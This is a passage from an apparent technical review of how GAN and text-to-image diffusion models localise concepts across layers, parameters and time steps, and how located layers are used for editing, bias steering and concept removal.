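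Dixit and colleagues also grouped filters by the parts of the image they affected and removed whole groups. Removing a group for brown hair turned one person's hair blond, and removing a group for blond hair turned another's brown. Removing a group for teeth changed an open smile to a closed-lip one. Removing the groups for teeth and eyes together also closed the lips, but it left dark patches around the eyes.

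In their view, the generator can substitute another hair colour or a closed mouth because both are natural alternatives, while a face has no natural alternative to eyes. They attribute the realistic results to adversarial training, which rewards convincing images. However, the generator was never trained with filters missing, and the published images don't show whether later filters changed their contributions or only rendered what remained. The images are also a few chosen examples, with no count of how often removing filters produced a realistic face.

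Whether a concept seems to survive suppression depends on what the test checks for. With the closed lips, a researcher who checked only for a mouth would find no effect, while one who checked for teeth would find complete removal. Similarly, suppression in the digit generator could remove the left-hand strokes of an 8 and leave a convincing 3, and a test that checked only for a digit would miss the change.

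### How far the studies agree on depth

The table compares what four of these studies found from the front of the generator to the output.

| Study | Where the code enters | What the researchers measured | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | First layer | Overlap of activations with objects | Almost no matches | Objects and parts | Materials, edges, colours |
| Yang and colleagues | Every layer | Response to changes in the code | Layout | Objects, then attributes | Colour scheme |
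| Wu and colleagues | Every layer | Location of each style channel's effect | Few local effects | Local parts | Few local effects |
| Dixit and colleagues | First layer | Contribution to each pixel | Facial features | Finer details | Red, green and blue |

Studies of other GANs agree that generators form large-scale structure before fine texture and colour. *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) tested what a linear readout can recover from each layer of a Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. It reports that object outlines became finer towards the output and that the most informative layers were often near the middle.

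The studies agree less on which layers hold objects. Dixit and colleagues place facial features in the first layer, where Bau and colleagues found almost no channels that matched objects. Both results can be correct, because a channel on a very coarse grid can affect the mouth even if its activations don't match the mouth's outline. One generator also has six layers and the other has 14, so the same layer number refers to different stages of image generation.

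Some of the shared order comes from the architecture. All these generators start with a small grid and enlarge it. If a 4 by 4 grid produces an image of 256 by 256 pixels, each position in the grid covers a block of 64 by 64 pixels, so a single activation there can't specify the edge of a leaf. Near the output, an activation affects only a few pixels and can't move a whole bed. A generator with random weights would have the same limits, so repeating the measurements on one would show how much of the order comes from training.

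The pattern also partly reflects how concepts are measured. IoU favours layers whose grids are fine enough to trace an object, and the test for local activity excludes layout and overall colour. Agreement between methods is therefore most convincing when the methods have different biases. For example, Yang and colleagues did not require a channel to match an object's outline, but they also found that objects responded most in layers between those for layout and those for colour.

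The same order of concepts across layers appears in the Progressive GAN and in the face generator of Dixit and colleagues, so it does not require latent injection. Wang and colleagues credited their connection with separating shape and colour in ICGAN, but other convolutional generators show a similar arrangement without such a connection, so the arrangement alone is weak evidence that the connection has this effect.

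The same order can also mean different things in the two kinds of generator, since only latent injection lets colour first enter at a late layer. The depth at which a concept becomes visible doesn't limit where a researcher can control it. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a module that predicts and steers a set of chosen concepts from one intermediate point in a trained generator.

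## Where do text-to-image diffusion models hold concepts?

A GAN generates an image in a single pass, but a text-to-image diffusion model runs the same network many times. It starts from random noise, and at each time step the network predicts the noise in the current image and the model removes some of it, until a clean image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and cross-attention layers throughout the network use these vectors, as Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*. This is latent injection with a prompt instead of a latent code. SDXL, one of the models they study, has 70 cross-attention layers, so the prompt enters the network 3,500 times in a run of 50 time steps.

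The time steps add a second axis to any claim about location. If $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $y$ is the prompt, each step computes

$$x_{t-1} = F(x_t, y, t)$$

with the same weights. A layer might determine the background colour in the early steps and have no influence on it later. Information can also leave a layer in one step and return to it in the next through the half-finished picture. Suppose a researcher suppresses the layer that made the background red, but only from the twentieth step onwards. The picture is already reddish by then, so the other layers can keep it red. The result would suggest that the layer has nothing to do with colour.

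Visual autoregressive models don't denoise, but they have a similar second axis because they generate an image at a series of scales, from coarse to fine. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that concepts first appear at certain coarse scales and at only a few positions, and that methods designed to find layers in diffusion models locate these concepts poorly.

A model that can use the prompt at every layer may not do so for every concept. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces an object's identity through a diffusion transformer, a newer design built from transformer blocks. In the first layer, the image positions receive the object's identity from the prompt. In the second, the tokens of a text template receive it from the image positions and then maintain it. Early blocks establish the identity, middle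 blocks carry it forward, and late blocks refine the result. For this concept, the later blocks depend on what the earlier ones passed on, much as they would in a plain chain of layers.

### Selecting parameters by gradient

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used gradients to select individual parameters of Stable Diffusion, an openly released diffusion model, in *Cones*. They wanted the model to draw a particular subject, such as one person's cat, from a few photographs. Their loss $L$ measures how badly the model reconstructs the photographs, with a further term that preserves its general idea of a cat. For a parameter $\theta$ in the attention layers, the score is

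$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Shrinking $\theta$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the loss by about $-\varepsilon$ times this score, so a positive score means that moving the parameter slightly toward zero would make the subject easier to draw. Liu and colleagues sum the score over several successive parameter values and select the parameters whose total exceeds a threshold. Using several values could in principle capture some of the curvature that a single gradient misses. But the faster version they use in practice assumes that the parameters stay close to their original values, so it covers little of the path to zero.

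Setting the selected parameters to zero made the subject appear in the generated images. One subject required about 1.3% of the attention parameters, and four subjects together required 7.0%. The parameters selected for a cat and a wooden pot hardly overlapped, with only 2.4% shared in the one layer illustrated.

Liu and colleagues call these parameters "concept neurons", but the test reverses the one on the digit generator, where suppression should make the concept disappear. The photographs were supposed to introduce a new subject, so there is no reason to think the model already stored this particular cat. The experiment identifies parameters whose removal lets the rest of the network draw the cat, but gives little evidence about where the network represents cats.

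A more recent method looks for concepts that the model can already draw. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, generate an image from a prompt and measure the match between the two with CLIP, a network that compares images with text. They compute the gradient of this match with respect to the cross-attention parameters and take its absolute value. They select every parameter above the threshold

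$$\gamma = \mu + \xi\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and $\xi$ is usually 2. In one test, raising $\xi$ from 1 to 3 reduced the number of selected neurons from 34 to 7.

Unlike a fixed fraction, this threshold lets the number of selected parameters vary, but it works only for concepts that depend on a small minority of parameters. Suppose 5 of 100 parameters score 11 and the rest score 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the threshold is about 5.9 and the method selects the five high-scoring parameters. If 30 parameters score 11, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation to about 4.6, so the threshold is about 13.2 and the method selects none. In any distribution, at most a fifth of the scores can be two or more standard deviations above the mean, so the method can never select most of a layer, even when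 a concept depends on most of it.

Mansi and colleagues also switched off the selected neurons. Switching off 23 neurons removed Van Gogh's style but also damaged unrelated images, such as a realistic picture of a man. The model could still draw dogs after all 14 neurons selected for dogs were switched off. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the whole network.

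The dog result has the same weakness as the surviving digit in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because the 14 neurons may have been too few or the wrong ones. The search also covered only cross-attention layers. The Van Gogh result is ambiguous too, because the damage to unrelated images means the 23 neurons were not specific to the style.

### Parameters and activations

Wang and colleagues scored activations, whereas these two methods score parameters. The two kinds of score are closely related. Consider a layer that computes $y_{t,p,i} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,a_{t,p,j}$ at each time step $t$ and position $p$, where $a$ is its input and $W$ its weights. By the chain rule,

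$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_{t,p,i}}\; a_{t,p,j}.$$

The gradient for a weight includes, as a factor, the activation that the weight multiplies. A weight whose input is always zero therefore has a gradient of zero, so this method avoids the silent channels that the digit generator's score can select. But the gradient is summed over time steps as well as positions, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel across time. A weight whose contributions total +3 in the early steps and −3 in the late steps gets a gradient of zero, even though it affects the concept throughout.

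A researcher can suppress an activation in one image, or only in the first ten time steps, but setting a weight to zero changes every image the model generates afterward, so the effect on other concepts matters much more.

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) score weights without any gradient in *ConceptPrune*. They look at the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion, which process each position separately after the attention layers. They run the model on pairs of prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". If $\lVert h_j \rVert$ is the overall size of input $j$ to a layer across one set of prompts, the score of a weight is

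$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert h_j \rVert.$$

A weight is selected at a given time step if its score for the Van Gogh prompts is among the highest in its row and is higher than its score for the plain prompts. The weight is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the second condition is met whenever the input is larger for the Van Gogh prompts, even if the difference is tiny.

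This score measures how strongly a connection is active, not how much it affects the image, so a weight can score highly even if later layers cancel its contribution. But the score needs no backward pass, and it avoids saturation and the other problems of gradients.

Chavhan and colleagues combine the weights selected in the first 10 of 50 time steps and set them all to zero. These weights make up less than 3% of those searched, or about 0.12% of the model, but zeroing them is enough to remove most of the concepts tested. They take this as a sign that the model forms styles and objects early in generation. However, the weights stay at zero for all 50 steps, so the experiment does not test when the model uses them.

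Chavhan and colleagues also removed ten types of object, one at a time, without further training. On average, a classifier recognised the removed object in only 1.8% of images and the other nine in 80.4%. Suppression can therefore remove an object, even though dogs survived in the experiment of Mansi and colleagues, which suppressed fewer weights in a different kind of layer. Removing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed some related breeds.

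### Where the prompt has its effect

A researcher can also change the prompt that some of the network's layers receive, without altering its weights or activations directly. According to Staniszewski and colleagues, Samyadeep Basu and co-workers first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for styles, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion. Basu's group later fed a different prompt to selected cross-attention layers and found that only certain layers determined a given style or object.

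In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to three diffusion transformers, PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). Their prompts cover six categories: 1,108 artistic styles and smaller sets of celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals, and violent or sexual content. Each prompt has a neutral version, such as "a character walking through a desert" for "the Batman walking through a desert".

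To rank the blocks, they measure how much the tokens for the concept add to the image. For image position $i$, text token $j$ and attention head $h$, the *attention contribution* is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_h \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\; v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the share of the position's attention that goes to the token, $v^h_j$ is the information the token carries, and $W^h_o$ converts this information into a change to the image's activations. A token can receive most of the attention and still contribute little if it carries little information. Zarei and colleagues average the contribution over positions, prompts and random starting points to score each block. They then feed the neutral prompt to the $K$ blocks with the highest scores and the original prompt to the others.

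Neutralising four blocks in PixArt-α was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Simple, abstract styles, such as Patrick Caulfield's and James Turrell's, generally required fewer blocks than detailed, heavily textured ones. The evidence for this pattern is informal, because Zarei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the groups of artists instead of measuring the properties of each style.

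The highest-ranked blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of the network in SANA but more widely spread in PixArt-α. In FLUX, neutralising only two blocks noticeably weakened the depiction of copyrighted characters, whereas the depiction of animals depended on more blocks.

The FLUX figure may understate the number of blocks involved. In PixArt-α, every block receives the same text vectors directly from the encoder, so changing the prompt for one block does not affect the others' text vectors. In FLUX, each block updates the text vectors and passes them to the next. Zarei and colleagues replace the text vectors entering the selected blocks with those from a neutral run, but they do not say whether they restore the originals afterwards. If they do not, the following blocks also receive text vectors that lack the concept.

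### Ranked removal as accumulative ablation

Raising $K$ is a form of accumulative ablation that adds blocks in order of their scores instead of from front to back. It also replaces the prompt with a close match instead of zeroing activations. Both changes are improvements because the order no longer depends on depth and the blocks still receive a normal prompt.

The number of blocks it takes to remove a concept doesn't distinguish redundancy from distributed encoding. Removing Van Gogh's style could take 12 blocks because each can produce it alone or because each supplies a small part of it. Giving a Van Gogh prompt to a single block and a neutral prompt to the rest would help tell the two apart.

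The figure of 12 also depends on the ranking. If the ranking puts an important block too low, $K$ has to rise until it includes that block and all the less useful ones above it. So 12 is an upper limit on the smallest number of blocks whose removal would be enough.

Zarei and colleagues tested the ranking against every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α, including sets that wrap around from the last block to the first. The best set lowered the average style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking thus achieved about 86% of the best set's reduction in about one twenty-eighth of the time. A search that included non-consecutive blocks might have found an even larger reduction.

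Even a perfect ranking would show only where the style enters the image from the prompt. Other layers may then turn that information into brushstrokes. Chavhan and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style by changing feed-forward layers, which receive no direct input from the prompt. The two results are compatible if attention layers bring in the information and feed-forward layers use it.

A block can also matter for every concept because it prepares the text. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes an early block of this kind. Disturbing it causes a mismatch between prompt and image that later blocks cannot repair, so Van Gogh's style would disappear along with much else. Zarei and colleagues' neutral prompts largely avoid this problem because they keep the rest of the sentence.

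### One layer for written words

Staniszewski and colleagues found much stronger localisation for words that appear in the picture, such as those on a sign. They ran a model on a prompt like "A sign that says STOP", then again with another word in place of "STOP". They copied the text information from one attention layer of the second run into the first, and used text-recognition software to see which word appeared in the image.

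The identified layers are three of 70 in SDXL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, and they contain between 0.2% and 0.6% of each model's parameters. The table shows how closely the writing in the images matched each word, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after copying the information into those layers.

| Model | Original word, before | Original word, after | New word, before | New word, after |
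|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

The measure compares letters, so two unrelated words score a little above 0.2. After the change, the original word scored about as low as an unrelated one, although every other layer still received the prompt that contained it. The other layers could not restore the word, so they did not hold complete working copies of it. In DeepFloyd IF, the new word scored almost as high as the original had before the change. In Stable Diffusion 3, the new word scored much lower, so changing the layer removed the old word better than it wrote the new one.

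When Staniszewski and colleagues copied a prompt with a different word and scene into these layers, only the writing in the image changed. In SDXL, the image's similarity to the original scene stayed at about 0.72, and its similarity to the new scene at 0.44.

This test is more informative than removing a concept because it shows both that the old word depends on the layer and that the layer can introduce a new one. Writing may be more localised than painting style, but the contrast with Van Gogh's style is still hard to interpret because the two studies used different models and tests. Running the copying test with "in the style of Van Gogh" on PixArt-α would make the comparison fairer.

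### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The methods that change the prompt all require it to mention the concept. Given the prompt "a photo of a person", the model generates someone with an apparent gender, age and race, though the prompt specifies none of them. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied these unspecified attributes in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*. They generated images from such prompts, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the label from the activations at each layer and time step.

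The probes were more accurate on activations taken after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the middle of Stable Diffusion. Self-attention lets positions in an image exchange information and does not take the prompt as input. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that it combines separate random cues, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, into a consistent person.

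As in the GANs, information can be present before a probe can read it easily. With the prompt fixed, differences between images can only come from the random noise. If the model adds no noise after the start, the initial noise already determines the person's apparent gender. Yet the linear probes were weak in the early time steps, when this information was already present.

Zaleska and colleagues therefore also intervened by taking the direction that best separated, for example, men from women, and adding it to the activations of a few layers after the first 15 time steps. They measured bias as the distance between the groups' actual and desired proportions, so lower scores are better. For two groups and a target of equal shares, a score of 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10, and 0.085 to about 56 to 44. The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

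| Intervention | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering worked better after self-attention for gender, age and race. But fine-tuning, which changes the weights of the chosen layers, worked better in self-attention layers only for gender, and in cross-attention layers for age and race. Fine-tuning self-attention layers made the age bias slightly worse than in the original model.

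This disagreement weakens Zaleska and colleagues' claim that self-attention is the true location of these decisions. Steering takes its direction from the probe, so it should work best where the probe is most accurate, even if other layers influence the outcome just as much. Fine-tuning doesn't use that direction, and its results don't consistently favour self-attention.

They also trained probes to distinguish images where the prompt specified a man from images where the model drew one without being told to. Across eight attributes, the probes were right 57% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They think the model determines these attributes differently when the prompt doesn't specify them. The difference in wording could explain part of this result, because a longer prompt changes the activations even when the image would have been the same.

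Where a diffusion model holds a concept depends partly on whether the prompt names it. Searching the cross-attention layers can find where the word "woman" takes effect, but if the prompt contains only "person", there is no gendered word to trace.

### Do the located layers help with editing and removal?

Several of these studies edited images or removed concepts using the layers they found. The most useful comparisons apply the same change to the selected layers, to random layers and to all layers.

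| Study and measure | Selected layers | Random layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaleska and colleagues: images steered successfully | 83% | 51% | 91% |
| Zaleska and colleagues: similarity to original image | 0.893 | 0.932 | 0.779 |
| Staniszewski and colleagues: toxicity of the writing | 0.003 | – | 0.000 |
| Staniszewski and colleagues: change to the image | 48.2 | – | 79.4 |

In the first comparison, Zaleska and colleagues asked SDXL for a photo of "the USA president" and steered the result towards Barack Obama, using a selected 20 of its 70 self-attention layers. Selecting layers clearly helped. Steering all the layers worked slightly more often but changed the rest of the image much more. Steering random layers still worked in half the cases, so layers outside the selected set could also influence which president appeared.

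In the second comparison, Staniszewski and colleagues replaced offensive words in prompts for SDXL with harmless ones. Giving the edited prompt to only three layers removed almost as much offensive writing as giving it to the whole model, and changed the image about 40% less, measured by squared error. They found the same pattern in the other two models.

They also fine-tuned SDXL to render text in images more accurately. Training all the cross-attention layers improved the text faster at first, but after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) the images became much less varied. Training only the three selected layers eventually produced better text and kept most of the variety.

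Random layers are a harder baseline to beat in fine-tuning, because training fewer parameters can limit the damage to other abilities. When Zaleska and colleagues fine-tuned cross-attention layers selected by changing the prompt, gender bias fell to 0.515, compared with 0.542 for random layers. The differences for age (0.699 and 0.733) and race (0.485 and 0.537) were also small. Targeting the selected layers helped, but much less than it did with steering.

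Zarei and colleagues removed artistic styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning five of its 28 blocks. This erased the styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, ran 15% to 20% faster, used about 30% less memory and did less damage to other images. They compared fine-tuning the selected blocks with fine-tuning the whole model, so some of these benefits could come from training fewer blocks rather than from choosing the right ones.

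Five blocks are also fewer than the 12 or so that Zarei and colleagues had to neutralise for Van Gogh. The two results are compatible because a fine-tuned block can counteract a style that other blocks still supply, as well as withhold information itself. As with class unlearning in image classifiers, successful removal doesn't show that the changed layers held the concept.

Mansi and colleagues found that the best parameters to change may differ from one update to the next. The set chosen by their gradient score shifted after every update, so they selected it again each time. To test reselection separately, they added it to SalUn, an earlier method that selects its parameters once. The updates required fell from 1,300 to 900, but the total time rose from two hours to six. Their own method took 60 to 100 updates and less than an hour, although it also uses a different score and training objective.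 It reduced the presence of Van Gogh's style from 0.883 to 0.183, while the presence of the other things named in the prompt fell from 0.933 to 0.817. This second drop was mainly in subjects that Van Gogh often painted, such as flowers and trees.

Setting weights to zero without retraining can remove a style more completely, but it can also make other images somewhat worse. Chavhan and colleagues reduced the similarity between images and prompts for five artists from 42.1 to 26.9, more than any of the four earlier methods they tested. The FID for ordinary images rose from 14.5 to 16.9, while two of the earlier methods kept it below 16.

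*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) handles shared weights differently, by replacing one layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce the layer's output using only a few active features at a time. A researcher can then switch off the features for one concept and leave the rest. The paper reports that this works in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and an autoregressive model called Infinity, and describes the replaced layer as an internal bottleneck. If most of the information about an image has to pass through that layer, switching off features there can remove many concepts, whichever layers first produced them.
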